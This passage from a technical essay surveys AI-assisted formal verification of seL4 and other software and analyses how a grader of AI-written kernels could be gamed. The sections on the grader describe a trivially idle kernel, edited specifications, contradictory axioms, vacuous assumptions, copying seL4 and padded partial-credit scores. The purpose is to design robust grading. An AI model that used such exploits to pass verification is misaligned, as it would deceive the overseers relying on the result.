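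The third system, *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), needs no training. It gives an ordinary language model examples of how earlier proofs continued from a similar point. The test set had 223 theorems at three levels of difficulty. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, PROMISE proved 77 of the 100 easiest, 36 of the next 100 and 7 of the 23 hardest. In the first two groups, it proved 85 and 40 with GPT-3.5-turbo, but only 69 and 33 with the more capable GPT-4.1. Ahn and colleagues suspect that their detailed prompt prevented GPT-4.1 from using better strategies of its own.

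PROMISE's main example shows how much a large library of existing proofs can help. The target theorem states that the kernel's top-level function preserves the abstract invariants. PROMISE found the same theorem for the deterministic version of the specification, with an identical two-line proof. A kernel with new data structures will have few such closely matching proofs to copy from, at least until its own proof is well advanced.

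Ahn and colleagues list directories for general libraries, abstract invariants, security and capDL, but not for either of the two refinement proofs. The neuro-symbolic system's theorems came from across the seL4 project, including the refinement proofs, and the system beat the earlier methods in every category.

All three groups kept the target proofs out of their own training or retrieval data. But seL4's proofs have been public for years, so the underlying models may already have been trained on them. AutoReal's results probably don't come from memorisation alone, since the same model without the extra training or hints proved only one of the 105 invariant theorems. The neuro-symbolic system's longer proofs also shared little text with the human ones. Neither check rules out that the models had learned seL4's lemma names and habits of proof, which would help less with an unfamiliar kernel.

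These success rates are best treated as a lower limit on what AI can do. The three systems mostly used small or old models, and even the newest, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. Those two failed to prove a theorem whose human proof has three steps, but they had little interaction with Isabelle beyond a few rounds of error messages. The agents that produced the large proofs of autumn 2026 are far more capable.

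### Someone has to find the theorems first

In all three studies, people had already chosen the state relation, discovered the invariants and divided the proof into thousands of lemmas. For a new kernel, the grader supplies a single theorem, and the candidate's author has to find the state relation, invariants and lemmas needed to prove it.

For example, suppose an AI system tries to prove that *allocate* is correct for the free list in the worked example, starting with a simple state relation in which the list must contain exactly the members of F. The code removes the first identifier, x₁, from the list, and the specification removes x₁ from F. For the relation to still hold, the rest of the list must not contain x₁, but the relation doesn't guarantee that. The list 1 → 3 → 1, for instance, represents F = {1, 3}. *Allocate* returns 1 and leaves 3 → 1, which still represents {1, 3}, but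 F in the specification is now {3}.

The code is correct because the kernel never builds a list with a repeated identifier, but the proof is stuck because the relation still allows such lists. The system has to find the missing condition, "no identifier occurs twice", add it to the relation and prove that *release* keeps it true. *Release* does, because it searches the list before adding anything. A counterexample finder like those in the neuro-symbolic system could produce the list 1 → 3 → 1 automatically, which would be a strong hint about the missing condition.

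In a real kernel, a stuck proof is harder to interpret because an invariant may be missing, the state relation may be wrong, or the code may have a bug. The necessary invariant may also concern a distant part of the kernel. For example, reusing memory safely depends on how every operation treats the capability derivation tree. Each new invariant also creates work throughout the kernel. With 518 functions and 80 invariants, about the numbers in the original seL4 proof, there are 41,440 function-invariant pairs. Existing tools such as *crunch* handle many of these automatically, but a wrongly guessed invariant could still waste months of people's work.

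Fast lemma proofs would help most here, even if AI were no better than people at guessing invariants. Changing an invariant can mean re-proving hundreds of lemmas, so a team working by hand will think carefully before doing it. An AI system that can redo these proofs overnight can try several versions of the invariant and keep the one that works.

### Can AI find invariants and intermediate specifications?

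The verified version of xv6 is the best evidence from a kernel, because AI agents helped write its intermediate specifications as well as its proofs. The work took two researchers 102 days, which is less than one person-year even if they did nothing else. But the researchers supplied the overall plan and could write specifications to suit the code, whereas a candidate's author has to meet a specification that somebody else wrote.

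In the Vero benchmark, the specifications are fixed and agents also have to find their own lemmas. The best agent still completed most of the repositories. It could choose code that was easy to verify. An AI system that writes a candidate kernel would have the same advantage, because it could replace a data structure that needs a difficult invariant.

In another case, Claude helped verify the borrow checker for the programming language Move, which rejects programs that use references to data unsafely. According to slides from Lean (2026), the verification took 27 working days, roughly a quarter of the five to six months estimated without AI. Claude handled routine cases, while people supplied the new proof strategies. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a similar division of labour, in which Claude Code completed many complex steps by itself but needed an expert to manage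 the formalisation as a whole.

Mathematics provides evidence of what AI can do with less supervision. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way to proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The seL4 dataset used for the neuro-symbolic system contains about as many theorems. Claude had to state its theorems precisely and fit them together, which is much of what the seL4 studies left out. But mathematicians had already worked out why Fermat's Last Theorem is true. A kernel has no such published argument, although an AI system that designed the kernel could write down why each part should work before attempting the proof.

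OSVBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests language models on a related skill, writing specifications for system calls in Hyperkernel, the verified kernel derived from xv6. Hyperkernel's verifier grades the specifications, and the models of the time had limited success on the 245 tasks. Grading against an existing kernel specification removes the need to write the top-level one, where a mistake would do the most damage. The new kernel's author may still want a middle layer like seL4's executable specification, but a mistake there is less dangerous because the refinement proof will fail if that layer contradicts the fixed specification above it.

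Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree with Kleppmann that once proofs take little effort, the difficulty moves to specifications, and they add that it also moves to models and the choice of abstractions. In their example, an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalise some of the company's own software, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes but did not establish that the software was correct. In grading, the grader supplies the specification and most of the models, but the candidate's author still has to choose the abstractions, meaning the state relation and any layers in between.

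### Proofs about compiled libraries

The largest verification project of autumn 2026 covered much more code than a microkernel, but it proved simpler properties. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

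The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running open-source code on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test has an entry point, which passes the input to the library. The proofs cover every input below a size limit, instead of trying one at a time as a test run does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives that limit as 64 megabytes. For each of the 239 entry points, the theorem is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The theorem applies to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

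Published counts of the proof's size differ. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports 180 million lines, which would be about 750,000 for each entry point. No team of people could have written the proof, whatever its exact length.

The project also provides indirect evidence about invariants, the properties that hold on every pass through a loop. A program that reads a 64-megabyte file may go through a loop millions of times, too many for a proof to follow one by one. The proofs must therefore use invariants, and somebody or something had to find them for a very large number of loops.

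The statement proved for each entry point is still much weaker than refinement, because it doesn't require the output to be correct. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. A kernel that returned an error for every system call might never crash, but it would fail refinement if the specification required any call to succeed.

The two tasks also differ in that an entry point processes one input and exits, while the effect of a kernel call depends on the calls before it. In seL4, even showing that a pointer is safe to use may require invariants about which capabilities exist, so a prover cannot fully separate memory safety from the kernel's logic.

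The library proofs had to rule out the same kinds of pointer error as the conditions that seL4's C parser generates. Proving those conditions, which is one part of a candidate's proof, probably takes little effort now if the necessary invariants are available.

### Proofs closer to refinement

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal. AI agents called AlphaProof Code proved more than the absence of crashes, verifying the app's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. A proof about the compiled program is useful because a protocol with a sound design can still fail through a coding mistake, which proofs about the design don't cover.

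Kohli and Chaudhuri report that the agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the total at about 6.5 million. According to the article, the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library. The proof is closer to what a kernel needs because it concerns what the program achieves, not only whether it fails. But it covers only selected guarantees, while the seL4 specification defines the result of every call.

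*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a smaller project's proof about everything a Linux process does when it runs one complete x86 program, including the standard C library compiled into it. The team used advanced AI models with guidance from human experts. The method works on binaries, so it can handle programs written in many languages, which would suit a Rust candidate. But the proof treats Linux as part of the program's environment, whereas a candidate kernel's environment is the bare processor, with its page tables, interrupts and privileged instructions.

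The closest match in logical form is a proof about a compiler. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes the verified back end of Solidus, which translates programs from Yul, an intermediate language for blockchain contracts, into code for the Ethereum virtual machine. The theorem is that each compiled program gives the same outputs as the original for all inputs, apart from details such as memory layout. Another company, Nethermind, had written the formal definitions of both languages.

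Solidus therefore meets a standard that its developers didn't invent, as a candidate kernel would. But they used a slightly modified version of Nethermind's definitions, and a grader would have to forbid even slight changes. A compiler is also easier than a kernel to verify piece by piece, as the BPF compilers were.

The Signal, Solidus and Fermat's Last Theorem projects all used Lean, while seL4's specification is in Isabelle and CertiKOS's is in Rocq. xv6 shows that AI agents can write very large proofs in Rocq, but the work described here includes no comparable success in Isabelle. Translating seL4's specification into Lean would let a candidate's author use the tools with the best record, but someone would then have to show that the translation preserves its meaning. Lean's tools also have limits. According to the slides from Lean, tools that turn code and specifications into proof obligations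 have not yet scaled well inside proof assistants.

### Which person-years has AI made cheap?

The original effort on seL4 falls into four parts, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Work | Original effort | Evidence that AI can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants for the first refinement | 6.4 person-years | Good for routine proofs; for finding invariants, mainly xv6, with expert help |
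| Matching the abstract and executable specifications | 1.6 person-years | Moderate: small models re-proved many existing lemmas |
| Matching the executable specification and the C code | Just under 3 person-years | Good for ruling out memory errors, weaker for functional correctness |
| Language model, proof libraries and automation | 9 person-years | Some, from AI-assisted work on x86 programs |

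AI can now cheaply produce short proofs of lemmas that someone has already stated. The neuro-symbolic team paid about $4.10 per theorem when it tried commercial models in its search. At that price, attempting 30,000 theorems would cost $123,000, perhaps one engineer's annual salary. Longer proofs would cost more, but the projects of autumn 2026 suggest that the volume of proof is no longer an obstacle.

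Repairing proofs should also become easier. After a kernel changes, most of the broken lemmas resemble ones that already have proofs, and PROMISE did best in that situation. This would help a candidate's author during development, when the code, the state relation and the invariants keep changing.

Among the general tools, an AI system can safely write proof libraries and automation, because the proof checker will reject any invalid proof that results. But people still have to review and test a formal model of Rust or of a processor, because if the model is wrong, the checker will accept valid proofs about a language or processor that differs from the real one. This is another reason for the grader to supply such models.

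The whole proof for a new C design might take about a year of expert time, judging by the two most useful figures. A fourfold speed-up, as with the Move borrow checker, would reduce 4.3 person-years to about 1.1. The xv6 proof, for a kernel about three-quarters the size of the original seL4, took less than one person-year. Neither project had to meet a kernel specification that its team could not change, so the proof could take considerably longer.

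The evidence is thinnest on that restriction. An AI system may have to reproduce seL4's object sizes, the order of its error checks and the points where it pauses a deletion, even where the new kernel's design would naturally differ. There is also little evidence about how often an AI system would find a workable state relation for a whole kernel without an expert's plan.

seL4's scheduler redesign would make a good test of both, because it disturbed invariants without changing the nondeterministic specification, and its human cost of 9 person-months is known. An AI system could start from the old proof and the new code, and researchers could measure how much expert help it needed to finish. The human solution is public, so they would have to use a model that had not seen it or make a fresh change of similar difficulty.

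## What must the grader control for a pass to mean something?

A kernel could satisfy seL4's specification and still be useless. The simplest example is a kernel that starts one program, handles a single system call, fault or interrupt, and then never lets any program run again.

### The always-idle kernel

seL4's nondeterministic specification lets the scheduler pick any runnable thread or the idle thread, and it does not reserve the idle thread for times when nothing else can run. In General Dynamics C4 Systems' *Schedule_A* (2014), the file that contains this rule, the two options are branches of a free choice, and a comment calls the scheduler "heavily underspecified". A kernel may therefore take the idle branch every time.

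Suppose such a kernel starts the first program, which requests a new thread. The kernel creates the thread, writes a success code into the program's register and switches to the idle thread. When an interrupt arrives, the kernel handles it and switches to the idle thread again, so the program never reads the success code.

The refinement proof still succeeds for a kernel that always schedules the idle thread, because the specification can also choose the idle thread at every step, and the registers and memory match. Every kernel entry ends, so the kernel also meets the termination requirement. It satisfies integrity too, because a program that isn't running cannot change anything.

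This trick would also save the kernel's author most of the work. No program ever makes a second call, so the kernel needs correct code only for what the first program can do in one call. The author can prove the invariant that the idle thread is always current after the first kernel entry, which rules out nearly all the states that made seL4 hard to verify.

The deterministic specification rules this kernel out because its function for choosing a new thread picks the idle thread only if every ready queue in the current domain is empty. But grading against it requires a candidate kernel to copy seL4's scheduling decisions exactly. The capDL specification does not solve this problem, because its scheduler file, *Schedule D*, also makes scheduling fully nondeterministic.

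A grader who wants to allow more designs could add a separate scheduling rule to the nondeterministic specification. Here is how four schedulers would fare under three possible rules:

| Scheduler | Never idle while a thread is runnable | Every runnable thread eventually runs | Run a highest-priority thread of the current domain, and idle only if it has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always idle | Fails | Fails | Fails |
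| Always favours the oldest runnable thread | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Gives all threads equal turns | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| seL4's own | Fails if there are several domains | Fails | Passes |

The two simplest rules would reject seL4. seL4 idles when the current domain has nothing to run, even if threads in other domains are waiting, because using the spare time could leak information between domains. It also lets higher-priority threads keep lower-priority ones waiting indefinitely. The third rule fits seL4 and still lets a candidate choose among threads of equal priority. To use it, the grader would have to add priorities and domains to the state of the nondeterministic specification. The deterministic specification already includes them.

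The third rule lets a kernel always favour one of several equally urgent threads. The refinement theorem can't enforce a requirement that each of them "eventually" runs, because it compares finite lists of events, and a thread that hasn't run by the end of a list might still run later. The grader would need either a fixed limit on the wait, such as 1,000 timer interrupts, or a separate theorem about infinite runs.

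A performance requirement would also catch the always-idle kernel, since it could not finish any benchmark. But a benchmark would miss a kernel that idles forever only after a rare sequence of calls.

### What the grader and the candidate's author each supply

The always-idle kernel exploits a weakness in the specification that the grader chose. An author who could edit the grader's files would not need one. Suppose a program for the identifier service always returns 7 from *allocate*, although the only identifiers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Control of any one of these five items would be enough to get it through:

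| Item | Change that makes the program pass |
|---|---|
| Specification | *Allocate* may return any number |
| Theorem | Refinement has to hold only for programs that never call *allocate* |
| User-visible state | The result register no longer counts as visible |
| Language or machine model | The instruction that loads 7 loads a free identifier instead |
| Permitted axioms | A new axiom states that 7 is always in F |

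The new axiom contradicts the specification, in which F never contains 7, and any statement at all follows from a contradiction.

The grader must therefore control all five. The author can safely supply the code, the state relation, the invariants and the proof, because the checker tests each of these against the grader's definitions. As an exception, the author can also choose how to model the source language if the proof reaches the compiled binary, because the grader's processor model then determines what the binary does.

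To control the specification, the grader must control every file it uses. L4.verified notes that the abstract specification uses interface files from the *design* and *machine* directories. An author with a new design would naturally want to replace the *design* files, which could change a constant in the specification. The grader should freeze all the files the specification uses and fix the theorem before loading anything from the author. Otherwise, the author's files could redefine a name or notation so that the theorem looks the same but means something else.

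The theorem also has to cover every way into the kernel. Anna explains in the forum post *Which code is verified?* that the seL4 team lists the kernel's entry points by hand. Isabelle then requires a proof or an explicit assumption for everything those entry points call. If a kernel's author wrote the list and left out page faults, the proof could succeed without covering the code that handles them.

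### Assumptions that nothing satisfies

A theorem can also be empty because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a test of AI systems that translate informal mathematics into formal statements. Given the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45), the system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable because it no longer applied to anything. Such errors require no intent to deceive, so a grader should expect them from honest authors too.

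seL4's own files contain assumptions that would become dangerous in a grading procedure. An empty state relation R should fail at the start condition of forward simulation, because it links no initial states. But General Dynamics C4 Systems' *KernelInit_R* (2014) assumes that condition as an axiom:

Init_E ⊆ {s : R(σ, s) for some σ in Init_A}.

Here Init_E and Init_A are the initial states of the executable and abstract specifications. If R is empty, the set on the right is empty, so the axiom implies that the kernel has no initial states. If the kernel has one, the axioms contradict each other and anything can be proved from them. If it has none, the theorem describes a machine that never starts. The same file contains the assumption that the initial states satisfy the executable specification's invariants, so an invariant that no state satisfies would cause the same problem.

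The seL4 team guarded against an empty relation R by proving that R links at least one pair of states. In Data61's *Init_R* (2021), both states describe a kernel with no objects or capabilities. According to the comments, the proof is meant to catch "silly mistakes", and the two states do not satisfy the invariants. A relation could therefore pass this check without linking any states that a working kernel could reach.

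This gap is reasonable in a project whose members wrote both the relation and the axioms. But for grading, no permitted axiom should mention anything that the candidate's author defines, so the start condition and the initial invariants would have to become theorems. *KernelInit_AI* (General Dynamics C4 Systems, 2014) also has an axiom that the abstract initial states satisfy the abstract invariants. That axiom could stay because it concerns only the grader's definitions, although a proof would be better.

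The grader can easily check a proof for extra axioms. Lean and Rocq each have a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and in Isabelle the grader can compare the finished theory's axioms with the permitted list.

### Reading the hardware state

The candidate kernel's author needs some control over how the kernel is observed in the theorem. Under the stronger version of refinement from Daum and colleagues, the kernel's author has to supply the function that translates its internal records into abstract ones, because only the author knows how those records work.

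The author's function must not report the registers or user memory. Otherwise, the program that always returns 7 could pass. It could keep a variable, used only in the proof, that records what the specification would have returned, and the author's function could report that variable as the result register. The grader should read registers and user memory directly from the machine model and let the author's function translate only the kernel's internal records.

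The grader must also supply the function that reads page tables, and that function must read them exactly as the processor does. Klein and colleagues strengthened their model of user programs so that a program can change only the memory that the kernel has mapped for it. Suppose a candidate kernel wrongly maps a page of program B's memory for program A, and the kernel author's function for reading page tables omits that entry. The proof succeeds because A can never write to the page in the model, even though A can overwrite B's data on a real processor.

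Assembly code is another way to avoid the proof. Klein and colleagues list 17 machine functions that the kernel uses for tasks such as flushing caches and masking interrupts, and they assume that these functions work correctly. One of them, *getIFSR*, returns the processor's record of a page fault. It contains a single assembly instruction, and the only assumption about it is that it leaves memory unchanged, which a reviewer can easily confirm.

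An author who could add to the list of assembly routines might put the whole operation of deleting a capability into assembly and assume that it works. The grader should set both the list and the assumptions about them, and preferably supply the routines too. An author who needs another routine would have to submit it for review or prove it correct against the processor model.

### What needs separate checks

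Even with all this under the grader's control, the theorem covers only what happens after the kernel has booted. A malicious candidate could contain a fully verified kernel that never runs. During boot, a kernel gives the processor the addresses of the code to run for system calls and interrupts, and the candidate's boot code could supply the addresses of unverified code instead. The grader should therefore supply the boot code or check after boot that those addresses point to the verified kernel.

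According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume that the assembly code and cache management are correct and that only the processor accesses memory. Many disk and network devices can write to memory directly, so a faulty driver could make one of them overwrite the kernel. A grader has to test or review the assembly code, cache management, and device access to memory on the hardware that the kernel will use.

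The proofs can also miss errors in how a kernel accesses its own memory. seL4 maps kernel memory at the same addresses in every address space, so its developers could model it as a simple array of bytes. They worked out by hand which conditions make this model safe, and the proof assistant does not check that their list is complete. A candidate that maps its own memory differently might make the model unsafe without causing any proof to fail.

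A grader who needs a guaranteed limit on interrupt delay also has to analyze each candidate's compiled code, because measurements can miss the slowest case. For seL4's longest delay before it handles an interrupt, Klein and colleagues measured 95 microseconds on real hardware, while their analysis of the compiled code gave an upper bound of 481 microseconds. The true worst case lies between the two.

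### How far can tests replace proof?

Testing takes much less work than proving a whole kernel correct, and it can cover parts that the theorem leaves out. seL4's history roughly indicates how many faults testing misses. Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and the port to x86 had uncovered 16 defects. Verification then uncovered another 144, so ordinary use had found 10% of the 160 known defects.

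Nobody had designed those projects to test the kernel thoroughly, so a good test suite would probably have found more. But most of the 144 defects were simple. Programmers had made typing errors, misread the executable specification or forgotten to update part of the code. For example, Arm's interrupt controller returns hexadecimal FF when no interrupt is waiting, but one piece of code checked for zero. According to Klein and colleagues, many of the simple mistakes that verification found could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

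None of the 144 defects came from a flawed algorithm, because the team had already verified the algorithms in the executable specification. A candidate kernel with a new design would not have that advantage.

seL4's test suite, *sel4test*, runs as an ordinary program on the kernel, so it could also run on any binary-compatible candidate. The always-idle kernel would fail it at once. But the suite's authors wrote it for seL4, and some of its tests expect threads to run in order of priority. A kernel with a lottery scheduler could fail those tests even though the nondeterministic specification allows it. Before using the suite, the grader would have to remove every expectation that goes beyond the chosen specification.

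The Haskell prototype, which has already run real user programs on a hardware simulator, could provide many more tests. A grader could run the same program on the prototype and on a candidate, then compare registers and memory each time the kernel finishes a call. The comparison would work well for message formats and error codes, where the specification allows only one answer. Where the specification allows several, it could reject a correct kernel. The free list and the bitmap in the identifier example both meet their specification, but they return different identifiers on the sixth call, and after that their states no longer match.

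A fair test therefore has to accept any permitted result. It also has to remember every state that could explain the results so far, because some choices show up only later. Suppose we loosen the identifier service so that *release* may either return an identifier to F or lose it for good. Identifiers 0, 1 and 2 are in use, so F = {3}. A program now releases 0 and then calls *allocate* twice:

| Observed event | Possible values of F |
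|---|---|
| *release(0)* | {3} or {0, 3} |
| *allocate* returns 3 | { } or {0} |
| *allocate* returns 0 | { } |

An error from the last call would also have been correct, and would have shown that the service had lost 0. If the call had returned 1, the program would have failed, because no possible state could have explained that result. A checker that guessed at the start whether *release* had lost 0 would wrongly reject one of the two correct outcomes.

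In general, if S is the set of possible states before event e, and the kernel returns v, the new set is

S′ = {σ′ : some σ in S can go to σ′ on event e with result v}.

The kernel fails as soon as S′ is empty.

Ridge, Sheets and colleagues (2015) used this approach in *SibylFS* to test file systems. They wrote a formal specification of what a file system may do in response to each call, and a tool translated it into a program that checks recorded results. They ran 21,070 test scripts on about 40 combinations of file system and operating system, and each full run took less than five minutes. One file system went into an endless loop and another leaked storage.

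In one test, a program renames an empty directory to the name of a directory that contains a file. The specification allows two errors, "already exists" and "not empty". One file system returned "operation not permitted" instead. The checker reported the mistake, then continued as if the file system had returned an allowed error, so that one fault would not spoil the rest of the test. An AI author would benefit from the same kind of feedback while developing a kernel.

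Keeping track of possible states can be very slow. An earlier checker for the network protocol TCP needed 2,500 processor-hours for around 1,000 recorded runs. Ridge and colleagues limited where their specification could branch and checked 20,000 runs in about a minute on a four-core machine.

seL4's abstract specification would need some work before anyone could use it this way. It defines the set of runnable threads by a logical condition on the whole state, which a computer cannot simply execute. It also lets some hardware operations change their part of the machine state arbitrarily, so a checker could not list every possible result. Someone would have to write an executable version and show that it agrees with the original. A mistake in it could mislead the author during development but would not affect the final proof.

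SibylFS is the best precedent for judging many independently written systems by one formal specification, but the specification did not stay fixed. When tests revealed unexpected behaviour in real file systems, Ridge and colleagues often extended the specification to allow it. They also made separate versions for Linux, OS X, FreeBSD and the POSIX standard, because a single difference between platforms could otherwise cause thousands of test failures. They wanted to describe existing systems as well as find faults in them. If a grader relaxed the specification whenever a candidate failed, any candidate could eventually pass.

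The SibylFS tests exercise 98% of the specification's code, but running a line once does not show that it gives the right result in every state. If a kernel misbehaves only when a 32-bit register holds one particular value, a million random tests would have about a 0.02% chance of finding the fault, whereas a proof covers every value.

Tests are therefore most useful before and after the proof. They can reject bad candidates before anyone spends months trying to verify them, and they can check booting, caches and speed in a kernel that has passed.

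### Has the author copied seL4?

Anyone can download seL4's code, specifications and proofs, and AI models have probably trained on them. A model asked for a new kernel might reproduce seL4 with different names. Tolmach and Klaus describe a similar case, in which the team behind the SysMoBench benchmark asked Claude to model a database's implementation of Raft, a published method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which had little to do with the database's code.

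The theorem still holds if the kernel was copied. If someone only needs a correct kernel, a verified copy of seL4 is as good as the original, provided its use complies with the licence. Copying matters when the grade is meant to measure an AI system's ability to design or verify a kernel. It also matters to someone who wants two different kernels so that one fault is unlikely to affect both.

Ordinary text comparison is a poor test of copying, because a model can easily rename variables and rearrange functions. An honest candidate will also resemble seL4 wherever the specification leaves no choice, for example in its message layout. A better measure would count only internal choices that the specification leaves open:

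- whether the kernel stores the capability derivation tree as a linked list with level information;
- where it draws the boundaries between functions;
- the order in which it updates its own records;
- which invariants the proof uses below the abstract specification.

Some agreement is likely even without copying, because many of these choices have only a few sensible options. The grader therefore needs a baseline from kernels written by people who have not studied seL4. If those kernels agree with seL4 on 10 to 15 of 40 listed choices, a candidate that agrees on 38 is probably a copy.

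The grader could also change the specification so that the public solution is wrong, for example by rearranging the message word, enlarging each capability slot from 16 to 32 bytes or reversing the order of two error checks. A model that relies on memorised code would tend to produce the old behaviour and fail. The grader could estimate how much a model depends on seL4's published code by comparing the model's success on the original and changed versions.

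Changes like these would catch only shallow copying, since a capable model could adapt seL4's code to the new numbers. Adding a new kind of kernel object would be a harder test, but the grader would first have to repair the abstract invariants and security proofs affected by the addition. The grader should also state which existing results an author may reuse. The abstract invariants hold for every passing candidate, so using them is no more a sign of copying than using a mathematics library.

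### Should a partly verified kernel get partial credit?

An author may finish the proof for most system calls and get stuck on the rest. Proving 90% of the calls should not earn 90% credit, because the calls depend on one another. The proof for each call assumes that the invariants hold when the call begins, so every other call must preserve them. If a malicious program can use even one unverified call to corrupt the capability derivation tree, a verified call that later reuses memory may expose one program's data to another.

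Credit for individual calls has a precise meaning if the theorem covers only runs that avoid the unverified calls. Such a theorem could be useful for a fixed system whose programs are known never to make those calls. But programs cannot avoid interrupts and faults, so the proof would always have to cover them. Credit should also be given for each operation on one type of object, rather than for each system call, since five of seL4's six system calls can each lead to many different operations.

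Separate grades for each layer are easier to interpret. An author might prove that a new executable specification refines the abstract one before proving anything about the C code. That would be a substantial achievement, because the equivalent proof for seL4 contains about 90% of seL4's invariants. But it would not be enough for a kernel that people intend to use. seL4 had reached roughly this stage when the C proof began to uncover the 144 defects.

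The check of seL4's compiled binary shows how to report a partial result honestly. At the lower optimisation level, it failed only for the fastpath and the functions with special hardware instructions. Klein and colleagues could still combine the other results into a theorem about the whole kernel by explicitly assuming that someone validates the remaining functions separately. This works because the C code already defines what each compiled function must do. An unfinished kernel proof might still lack the invariants its functions need, so its remaining assumptions would be harder to state and check.

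Partial scores could also help researchers track the progress of AI systems, as long as the systems can't inflate them. A count of proved lemmas is a poor score because an author can split one easy lemma into ten. It also doesn't measure how much of the hard work remains. The best system in the 2026 tests on seL4 proved about three-quarters of the theorems, but these accounted for only 36% of the lines in the human-written proofs. Credit for preserving invariants is just as easy to exploit, because the author chooses the invariants and can pick one that is always true, such as 1 = 1, which every operation preserves.

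A better score would count an operation only when the author has proved that it matches the specification and preserves every invariant used anywhere in the proof. If the author later adds an invariant, each operation would lose its credit until the author proves that it preserves the new one. The score could then fall sharply late in a project, as it should, because the earlier results did not yet form a complete proof without that invariant.

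A kernel that people will rely on should be graded pass or fail, with a list of the remaining assumptions. It should pass only if the grader allowed every assumption on that list at the start.
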